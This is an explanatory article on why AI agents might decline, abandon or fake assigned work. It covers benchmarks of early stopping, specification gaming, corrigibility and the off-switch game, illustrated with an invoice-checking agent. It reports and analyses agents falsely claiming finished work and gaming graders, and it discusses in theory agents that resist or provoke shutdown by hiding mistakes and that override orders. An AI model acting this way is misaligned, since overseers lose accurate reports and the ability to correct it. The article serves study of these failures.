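# Whether a capable AI with a narrow goal might decline assigned work

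## What it means for an AI to decline work

An AI system declines work when it leaves part of an assigned task undone, or does it badly, even though nobody has cancelled the task and there is time and budget left. The term describes the outcome, whatever the cause, so it covers both a refusal that a developer wrote into the system's rules and a stop caused by confusion.

The question now matters in practice because companies give long jobs to language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, raise the possibility that these models steer towards tasks they prefer or put less effort into the others. A stronger claim is that capable AI might keep the work it prefers and leave the rest to people.

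That bolder version appears in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (English version 1923), the play that gave English the word "robot". Its artificial workers now and then throw down whatever they are holding and gnash their teeth. The factory's managers call this a mechanical flaw, while a visitor, Helena, takes it for a soul or a kind of revolt. Experiments have found that language models choose some tasks over others when made to choose, but the worry that a real system would leave the dull jobs to people is speculative.

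### An agent that stops after 300 invoices

Suppose an accounts office gives an AI agent 10,000 supplier invoices and tells it to check each one against its purchase order and flag any mismatch. An agent here is a language model inside a software loop that lets it use tools. For each invoice, the agent opens the file, looks up the order, compares the two and records the result. After 300 invoices it writes a summary and the run ends. It has not opened the other 9,700 invoices, and it still has most of its allowed tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as opening a file) left.

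*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks, the software that runs the loop, and found that in 13 of them the signal to stop comes from the model's own output. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for instance, treats text of the expected type as the final output if no tool call comes with it. Under a rule like that, a progress note at invoice 300 could end the job even if nothing in the model amounted to a decision to quit.

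Real language models have behaved like the invented invoice agent. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size, in finance, logistics, manufacturing and four other settings. They looked at failed runs in which the agent itself had submitted a final answer. On the smallest tasks, 2.4% of those runs had met less than a quarter of their goals with more than half the tool allowance left. On the largest, the share was 54.0%, which is 36.3% of all runs at that size. In one large document task, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, submitted its answer after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. After a neutral prompt to confirm, it submitted again without working on another page.

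Stopping early is one of five ways an agent could decline work. It could refuse openly, replying that it will not process the batch. It could put less effort into all 10,000 invoices, comparing the totals but skipping the individual lines. It could spend the run on a different task that nobody asked for, such as reorganising the supplier database. Or it could forward the remaining 9,700 invoices to a clerk or a second agent.

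Some ways of declining work are much easier to notice than others. An open refusal is visible in the output, whereas reduced effort can produce a table of 10,000 rows that looks complete. The agent's own account is of limited help. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act as advocates for patients, 717 final summaries clearly claimed that the case was complete, but 233 of them came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes.

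An agent that runs out of budget fails without declining, as when the invoice agent works steadily and hits its limit at invoice 6,000. To separate the two cases, *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which has agents write whole software projects, counts both the runs where the agent called "finish" within 100 turns and the runs where it never called it. One of the models tested, Qwen3-Thinking, stopped early in 49.0% of tasks. GPT-5 did so in 13.4% and never called "finish" in 84.5%. Both models left a great deal of software unwritten, and a completion rate alone would hide the difference in how their runs ended.

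### Where a language model's objectives come from

A language model that checks invoices gets its behaviour from several kinds of training and from the text it receives in use, rather than from line-by-line programming. Each kind of training adds its own standard for a good result, and so does the text.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a vast body of text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers and adjust them so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes this as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for what the developers want, which is a sensible response to any prompt. Next-word prediction does not reward finishing a job. The text presumably includes work by plenty of people who wrote up only the first part of a task and sent it off, and a network that predicts well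 can reproduce that pattern too.

Developers next train the model on rated answers. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Rudner and Toner give an early case from robotics, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from people who watched pairs of videos and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The weakness of this method is that raters reward what seems right to them, and they can mistake a confident summary of 300 invoices for finished work.

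Reinforcement learning on tasks uses little or no human rating. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (for code, usually by running tests), and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This suits long agent jobs, where no person would want to read every step, but anything the program doesn't score doesn't directly affect training.

Developers also write documents that describe how the model should behave and what it should refuse. They can use these documents to produce training examples or grade answers, and they can include parts of them in the text the model reads during use.

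The prompt is the text an AI model receives when it is used. It includes standing instructions from the company that runs the product, the user's request, and any files and tool results that arrive during the work. It does not change the numbers in the network. "Check these 10,000 invoices" is part of the prompt, so an invoice agent's narrow goal may be only a few sentences given to a general system that training shaped for thousands of other uses. If the agent stops after 300 invoices, the cause may lie in its training or any part of the prompt, and may have nothing to do with invoices.

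### Intended objective, specified objective, learned goal

When instructions come from several sources, it helps to distinguish three things. The intended objective is what the designers wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. In the office's case, this is to have every invoice checked and every mismatch flagged. The specified objective is what they wrote down or rewarded, which may be a reward function, a grading rule, an instruction or a set of written rules. The learned goal is what the trained system actually pursues.

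Rudner and Toner make a similar three-part distinction. Their "ideal specification" and "design specification" match the intended and the specified objective, but their "revealed specification" is the system's observed behaviour. Behaviour is too coarse a measure here, because stopping at invoice 300 looks the same whichever goal caused it.

Misspecification is a gap between the intended and the specified objective. For example, the developers might have trained the agent with a grading rule that divides the number of correct checks by the number of checks made. After 300 correct checks, the score is 300/300, or 1. Further correct checks can't raise it, and one mistake on the next invoice would lower it to 300/301, so the agent keeps the best available score by stopping. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses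 the intended outcome. An instruction can have the same defect without any scoring. If the office wrote "check invoices until you are confident the process works", 300 clean invoices would arguably satisfy it.

Now suppose the grading rule was right and gave full marks only when the agent had checked every invoice in the batch, but no batch in training held more than 300. The goals "check every invoice" and "check up to 300, then report" would have earned identical marks, so training gives no reason to favour one over the other. An agent with the second goal would first leave invoices unchecked when it received a larger batch in the office, where nobody is grading. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

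An agent can also stop this way while pursuing exactly what the office wanted, because it loses its place. Agent software often condenses the older part of a long record to save room, and details go missing. Liu and colleagues found that when a step depended on earlier results lost in this way, 77.2% of first attempts passed the check, compared with 84.5% when the record still held those results in full. Condensing cannot explain every early stop, though, because the software had not yet condensed anything in the run that ended at 11 of 81 pages.

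### Seven explanations for one stop

The possible causes of the stop at invoice 300 come to seven.

| Explanation | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| It could not do the work | It lost its place in the list, or failed to find the remaining files |
| The instruction was unclear | "Check the invoices" could mean a sample, and 300 is a fair sample |
| The objective rewarded stopping | The grading rule gave its best score to a short, perfect run |
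| Other work served its goal better | Its goal was lower costs, and haggling with suppliers saves more than invoice 301 |
| A rule told it to refuse | Invoice 301 held medical details that a written rule put off limits |
| Training left a habit | It learned on short jobs that end with a report, so it reported |
| It prefers other tasks | Given the choice, it reliably picks something other than invoice checking |

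Several can hold at once. A habit of reporting early will do more damage where the instruction is also vague.

Most studies of agents that stop early have favoured explanations near the top of the table. *BABA-Bench* counted 1,053 incomplete runs, of which 744 ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open, and it gives the agents' failure to find a route to a solution as the main reason. *NL2Repo-Bench* blames overconfidence, meaning that the model's output treats unfinished work as complete. These are interpretations, and the same behaviour can often be explained in another way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max was assigned a whole research project. It produced a hypothesis, wrote "Ready for your next instruction" and ended after about 65 seconds without running an experiment. The study says that the agent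 "gave up", but the agent's closing words fit at least as well with a habit from ordinary chat, where the model writes a reply and the user speaks next.

The software around a model also affects what it does. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared an ordinary controller with one that ties stopping to evidence that the work is complete. Starting from unfinished work, agents stopped too soon in 40 of 66 cases under the ordinary controller and in none under the stricter one. This doesn't show that the agents were willing to continue, because the stricter controller would also keep an unwilling agent from stopping. Given three extra tool calls, only 17 of the 66 recovered and completed the task with evidence to support it. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of their finance tasks inside Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and got substantially different results from the same model. At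 least part of what looks like a trait of the model can therefore come from the software it runs in.

### What "preference" means

The last row of the table is easy to misunderstand. A preference here is a stable disposition to choose some tasks over others. A chess program that plays the same opening in nine games out of ten has a preference in this sense. Wang and colleagues adopt a definition of this kind so that they can measure what models choose without first settling whether models are conscious or feel pleasure.

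This definition separates what a model chooses from what it feels. A model that regularly picks metaphor-writing over alphabetical sorting may not be bored by sorting, and a model that feels nothing may still sort less diligently than it writes. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) acknowledges that it is an open question whether current language models have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Evidence about their choices does not settle that question.

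Taken alone, the stop at invoice 300 is very poor evidence of a preference, because nobody offered the agent anything else to do. To test for a preference, the office would have to offer the agent a choice between invoice checking and other jobs many times, in varying order, and see whether it kept choosing the other jobs when it then had to do them.

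## Why an agent with a narrow goal might refuse other work

Suppose an agent has a single final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and always picks the action it expects to serve that goal best. It would refuse to check invoices if it expected another use of the time to do more for the goal, even if it had no objection to the task itself. The theory of such agents comes from economics and philosophy, and most of it is older than today's language models. It describes idealised agents, and researchers disagree about how closely any real system resembles them.

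### The decision rule

The standard model gives the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how well that outcome fulfils the final goal. To judge an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility. If E[U | x] stands for the expected utility of doing x, the agent does an assigned task t only if

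E[U | t] ≥ E[U | a] for every alternative a.

The outcomes include everything that follows from doing the task or refusing it, such as payment, praise or a hand on the power switch.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains the theory with a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. (The function has to count real wins, because a robot scored on an internal tally could raise the tally without playing.) Suppose the owner asks the robot to check invoices for an hour, in which it could have won 2 games. Checking invoices wins no games, so the robot would refuse if its choice had no other consequences. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that if it refuses, there is a 0.3 probability that the owner will switch it off for the week, losing it 20 wins. Refusing then loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 wins on average and complying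 loses 2, so the robot checks the invoices. At a probability of 0.1 the expected losses are equal, and below that the robot refuses.

### Boredom and the orthogonality thesis

Dullness affects the robot's choices only if its utility function contains a term for it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the general point with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His example is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. That agent would value counting the billionth grain as much as the first, and more intelligence would only make it better at counting.

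Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent could pursue a goal that seems pointless, such as counting sand. His argument depends on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational being, but an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still carry out his plans without mistakes.

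Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which goals a particular kind of training produces. Bostrom allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model is not a copy of a brain, but it could have learned a tendency to avoid dull tasks from the human writing it was trained on, and only experiments can settle whether it has.

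### Working for pay, approval or survival

Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to share instrumental goals, which they pursue only because these help with something else. He calls this instrumental convergence, and lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as examples. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had called such tendencies "drives", and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests a felt urge, whereas people can pursue an instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return to stay out of trouble, without feeling an urge to do it.

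In Omohundro's account, these goals lead to crime. The chess robot needs money for chess books and tutors, so it robs banks. A robot too weak to rob a bank could get a job checking invoices. It would keep working as long as the pay let it play more chess than it gave up by working, and it would check the invoices carefully if careless work meant losing the pay. It might also work carefully to win its owner's approval, if the owner keeps running the robots that please and scraps the others.

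Good work is therefore weak evidence about an agent's goal. Bostrom warns that an agent which cooperates for instrumental reasons would stop as soon as it expected to do better by not cooperating. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an extreme version, in which an agent serves the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. In a milder version, a chess robot would stop processing invoices as soon as it had secured its own electricity supply. These conclusions are deduced from a theoretical model, and whether language models resist shutdown in experiments is a separate empirical question.

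The theory makes different predictions about assigning an agent a new task and changing its goal. Omohundro argues that the chess robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it also value checkers, because it would then play less chess for the rest of its existence. He allows that a system that has become very poor might accept payment to add a marketer's products to its goals, and that one facing destruction might accept a change that preserves some of what it values. By contrast, the chess robot might willingly play checkers for an afternoon in exchange for computing time. In the accounts office, a new instruction in the prompt is like the afternoon of checkers, and retraining is like the change to the utility function. If the invoice agent fitted the model, the office should expect it to resist retraining more than an odd job.

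Even an agent with a modest goal can keep working on it instead of taking on new work. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count and test them repeatedly. Each check increases its confidence less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as nothing else offers a higher expected utility. An invoice agent built this way would finish its 10,000 invoices and then, while appearing conscientious, recheck them indefinitely instead of starting the next batch.

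### Whether capable systems have such goals

Bostrom attaches conditions to instrumental convergence. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or whose equally powerful rivals have already taken them. Some goals would also lead an agent to seek its own shutdown rather than protect itself. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. Given access to its own off-button, it would press the button and stop, leaving any assigned work undone. The example is consistent with Bostrom's claim, which is only that a wide range of goals would lead an agent to protect itself. But nobody can infer from that claim how often training actually produces such goals.

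A more basic dispute is over why a capable system should have a utility function at all. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues from coherence. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that is safe from such losses must behave as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them where that doesn't take too many resources.

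Bostrom doubts that the pressure to be coherent is so general. Writing about inconsistent probabilities, he points out that an agent which doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or which refuses all bets, loses little by staying inconsistent and may save itself some effort. The theorem also allows the utility function to be about almost anything, which matters more for declined work. An agent that gives a value of 1 to following its latest instruction and 0 to everything else is coherent, and it never turns down a job it is able to do. We therefore can't conclude from coherence alone that a capable system will have a narrow goal that competes with its assignments.

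Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that an AI able to solve problems people don't know how to solve will behave roughly as if it chose actions for the sake of an outcome. Nobody knows the steps to cure cancer, for example, so people can only describe the outcome, and the system has to find its own way past obstacles that its training never included. The paper also argues that current training controls only very imprecisely which outcome the system pursues, so that outcome will probably differ from the one people intended.

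This argument answers the coherence objection for large scientific projects, if its premises hold. It is much weaker for office work, because it exempts AI systems that can do only simpler useful tasks, such as writing relatively simple code, and comparing an invoice with a purchase order seems to belong with those. But the exemption covers only systems limited to such tasks. If a company trained a general model for scientific research and then put it to work on invoices, the model would still have whatever goals the research training had given it.

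### Accepting correction

If the office ends up with an agent whose goal is slightly wrong, it will want to stop the agent, retrain it or give it other work. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists such correction. At the least, it must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair or report broken safety measures, and any new agents it builds should also be corrigible.

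By default, an agent that maximises a fixed utility function fails this test, because it can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues prove that the reward causes problems if it is either too small or too large, and a small invented example shows how.

Suppose normal work gives the agent a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can lower that chance to 0.1, perhaps by hiding its mistakes, or raise it to 0.9 by misbehaving in plain view. Either action reduces its utility by 1. The table gives the expected utility of each option.

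| Reward for shutting down | Work normally | Prevent the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

With a reward of 4, the agent does best by hiding its mistakes, and with a reward of 15, by provoking its own shutdown. In this example it works normally only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25, and easier ways of influencing the programmers would narrow that range towards 10. An agent that provokes its own shutdown is declining work, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* treats the same incentive as a major challenge to its own proposal, but argues that the problem is not so serious.

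If the reward exactly matches the value of normal work, the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. This falls short of corrigibility, because an indifferent agent has no reason to repair the button when it breaks. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals of this type and found that none met all their requirements.

They are also sceptical of adding a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour, because the agent would then have reason to search for forms of manipulation that the penalty's wording missed. They compare this to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

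### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a different kind of agent, whose goal is to do what is best for a particular human but which is unsure what that is. The agent has a task in mind. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the task and waiting while the human either lets it go ahead or switches the agent off.

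Suppose the agent believes the task is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a human who knows the task's true value, the human allows the good task and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for an agent than its best alternative, because the human will allow a good task and stop a bad one. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the task could turn out good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the task is good. Free information is worth having before a decision for the same reason. An agent with a fixed goal of its own gets no such benefit, since it learns nothing about what it should be doing when a human presses the off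 button.

If the human errs half the time, half the good tasks and half the bad ones go ahead, so deferring is worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1. Switching itself off is still worth 0, so the agent declines the task, even though its only goal is to serve the human. For an error rate e, deferring is worth 6 − 14e, so the agent defers as long as the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

An unreliable supervisor can also produce the opposite failure, in which the agent acts without asking. If the chance that the task is good rises to 0.8, acting at once is worth 4 and deferring to a supervisor who decides by coin toss is worth 2, so the agent goes ahead. Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let its passenger switch it off.

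Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants has a stronger reason to defer but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that their model treats the human's decision as the agent's only source of information. If there were other sources, an agent might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it could elsewhere and then decide for itself.

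### How much the off-switch result assumes

The original analysis of fallible humans assumed that the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice always depends on just five statistics, so the trade-off between the agent's uncertainty and the human's reliability doesn't depend on the original assumptions.

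Other assumptions are harder to remove. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small chance of misunderstanding can undo the result. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth slightly more, 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice would say no in the 10% of cases where she would dislike the hotel. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is fooling herself, Rob does better to book without asking.

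Reversing Neth's numbers, so that the booking is worth somewhere between −90 and 10, gives a case of declined work. Doing nothing is worth 0, and asking Alice is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if her answers are perfectly clear. An error rate of about 1.2% again wipes out the advantage of asking. Rob then leaves the hotel unbooked without asking, so Alice has no chance to say she wanted it.

Neth also questions whether real systems would reason as the proof requires. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the exact rules of probability, which is computationally intractable in general. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can have good reason to avoid information, because the information might mislead it. Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to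 a decision rule of this kind.

A defender of the off-switch approach could reply that Rob is right not to defer to someone whose answers are unreliable. Neth accepts this where Rob's starting beliefs are sensible. But the approach was meant to spare designers from writing down human preferences correctly, and it now requires them to write down the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. A defender could also reply that failures would be rare. Neth answers that even one irreversible failure could be catastrophic, and that misleading signals about preferences are common in ordinary life.

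Soares and colleagues raised a related worry before the off-switch game appeared. They imagine an agent that is built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain about what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. The agent is uncertain only about the questions its designers left open, so if they chose those questions badly, it has no reason to let anyone correct the mistake.

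### Obeying orders or inferring what people want

In the off-switch game, the human makes one decision about one task, but someone who supervises an agent for months gives it many orders, and the agent can learn from all of them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a series of orders. One follows every order, while the other uses the orders to estimate what the human values and does whatever scores best on that estimate.

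A robot that infers what the human wants from their orders does better than one that always obeys when the human sometimes gives mistaken orders and the robot's model of the human is right. For example, a long record of orders for careful work can outweigh one careless order. The gain comes entirely from disobedience, since a robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it gets. If the human never gives a mistaken order, the ideal inferring robot always obeys, and the two robots perform equally well.

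Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which a robot chose among 10 actions, each described by 10 features that the human might care about. As the robot learned what the human cared about, its advantage over a robot that always obeyed grew and its obedience fell, until it followed only orders that were the best choice. When the human made more errors, the eventual advantage was larger, but it took longer to appear because the orders carried less information.

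Mistakes in the robot's model can reverse the result. When Milli and colleagues left features that mattered to the human out of the model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was far less harmful. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

Suppose the invoice agent's model of the office has two features, money recovered and time saved, and counts both as good. The manager orders it to check a batch of £3 invoices because an auditor requires a complete record, but the model doesn't include audit requirements. Skipping the invoices saves time and loses almost no money, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and moves on to larger sums. More orders of the same kind may not help, because no weighting of money and time would make the £3 invoices worth checking. Milli and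 colleagues prove that a robot of this type will never carry out an order that no weighting in its model could justify.

They also propose a safeguard. One version of the robot picks the weights that make the human's orders most likely. In theory, it should obey the first order it receives unless no weights could make that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the safeguard improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when they were not.

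Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow an order, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. Their simulated humans make random errors that become rarer as the stakes rise, and the researchers acknowledge that real people don't behave this way. The safeguard also depends on which orders come up during the trial period. If the manager's first ten orders all concern large invoices, the agent may see no sign that its model omits an auditor.

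## Objectives that score best when the work is not done

An agent can pursue exactly the objective its designers wrote and still leave the work undone if the objective is misspecified so that stopping, or reporting the job as finished, scores higher than doing the work. The agent does not need to prefer some tasks over others or have any goal beyond the score.

### When quitting pays

Suppose the accounts office trains its agent on small batches of invoices that take 8 steps each. The agent loses 1 point per step, to discourage delay, and gains 10 for checking a batch correctly (these numbers are invented). If the agent succeeds with probability p, working scores 10p − 8 on average and quitting at once scores 0, so the agent should work only if p is above 0.8.

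An agent with a 0.6 chance of success expects to lose 2 points by working, so it quits. If better training raises that chance to 0.9, it expects to gain 1 point and does the job, even though its objective and its attitude toward the work haven't changed.

The same calculation can lead an agent to stop halfway. Suppose it starts with a 0.9 chance of success and finds after 4 steps that many purchase orders are missing, which cuts its chance to 0.3. It can't recover the 4 points it has already lost, so only the remaining steps matter. Those would lose it another 4 points and earn 3 on average, so the agent stops.

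Suppose the agent can mark a batch of invoices complete in one step, and the grader gives a reward of 10 for the mark without checking the invoices.

| Option | Chance of success 0.6 | Chance of success 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job | −2 | +1 |
| Quit at once | 0 | 0 |
| Mark it complete without doing it | +9 | +9 |

Even an agent that never made a mistake would earn only 2 points by working, so getting better at checking invoices would not make honest work the best option. A more capable agent is also more likely to discover that it can earn points just by marking the work complete. Greater capability can therefore stop an agent from quitting but lead it to report work it hasn't done. Both failures are cases of specification gaming.

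The obvious remedy is to inspect the work. If the grader catches a share q of the false marks and awards no points for them, marking without working is worth 10(1 − q) − 1. For an agent with a 0.9 chance of success, honest work is then better only when q exceeds 0.8. A fine of 10 points per false mark caught would lower that figure to 0.4, if the grader can tell a false mark from an honest mistake. If the grader can't tell them apart and catches every faulty batch, the honest agent is fined a tenth of the time, and its average gain falls from 1 to 0. With any larger fine, the agent would do better to quit than to work honestly.

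### Penalties for wrong answers

Tests of factual knowledge have the same problem in a simpler form. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to grading. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" is never the best response, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used evaluations examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

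Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above 0 only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

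*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, gives the correct figure and tests such rules on four models from different companies: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered 4,326 factual questions with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

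These models erred by answering too readily rather than by declining work. But a developer who trained or selected models on that score alone would reward them for not answering. Whether that is a fault depends on how the penalty compares with the actual harm of a mistake. Suppose the accounts office gives its agent 1 point for a correct check, 0 for marking an invoice "unsure", and −9 for a wrong check. An agent that is right about each invoice 85% of the time expects 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 points from every check, so it scores best by marking all 10,000 invoices "unsure". The office then gets no invoices checked, even if it would have accepted a 15% error rate.

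Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They therefore want the threshold stated openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, so that one model can adapt to many thresholds. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning and found that moderate rewards could cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Developers face a similar trade-off when they train models to refuse harmful requests, since overly cautious models also refuse harmless ones.

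### What happens to anything the objective leaves out

Most objectives for office work omit something, such as the care an agent takes over each invoice. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the effects of such omissions mathematically. In the model, a person wants more of every attribute of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

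As a two-attribute example, suppose the invoice agent has 10 hours to divide between processing more invoices (x hours) and taking care with them (y hours). The office values the result at √x + √y, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The agent's objective includes only x.

| Hours on volume | Hours on care | Value to the office |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
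| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the agent starts at the top row, the office benefits at first. But the agent has no reason to stop at the middle row, so it ends up at a row that is worse for the office than the top one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's progress settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could trade the excess for more of something the objective includes. This may be tolerable, since an attribute's lowest possible value is sometimes not very low. In the invoice example, the agent can't spend less than zero hours on care, so the office's loss is limited.

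Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit. One condition is that any change to the world, pushed far enough, becomes either impossible or worse than any level of value the person names. This tends to hold when returns diminish. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage. If both hold, the robot will eventually take the world below any level of value the person names. The result holds whichever attributes the designer included and however the robot optimises.

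If an objective scores the report but not the checking, the theorem gives a reason to expect an agent to do less checking. But the theorem describes a robot that optimises until it can gain nothing more. Developers stop training long before that, and may stop while training on the incomplete objective still helps, as it does between the first and second rows of the table.

One remedy in this model is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in its objective would be a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult, because the robot would have to avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of things. Another is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, but this guarantees nothing if the robot might do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain in its score. Without further assumptions about the robot, the person's safest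 policy is to switch it off at once, which yields a gain of zero and leaves the work undone.

To avoid that conclusion, they assume that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so lets it raise one in the objective. A person can then be sure of improvement by including the attributes that matter most at the moment and revising the list before the robot has changed things much. For the office, this might mean rewarding volume until the backlog shrinks, then rewarding care.

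### Early cases of doing nothing

Simple versions of the problem appeared in computer games long before companies gave office work to language models. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that played Nintendo games by looking for button presses that increased certain numbers in the console's memory, such as the score. It played Tetris badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game and left it paused. A paused game can't be lost, and nothing in the program's objective required it to keep playing.

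Rudner and Toner describe a boat in a racing game that learned it could earn the most points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. The designers presumably took points as a sign of progress round the course, but the boat scored without making that progress.

Some proposals for making AI safer also reward inaction if designers apply them too strongly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that adds a large penalty for impact to the agent's utility function. It measures impact by comparing the likely state of the world with the likely state if the agent had never existed. The penalty is meant to prevent harmful side effects, but useful work also changes the world. If processing a batch of invoices earns 10 points and changes the world by 4 units, a penalty of 3 points per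 unit brings the score down to −2. An agent that does nothing has almost no impact, so it gets a higher score, close to 0.

### Claiming that the work is finished

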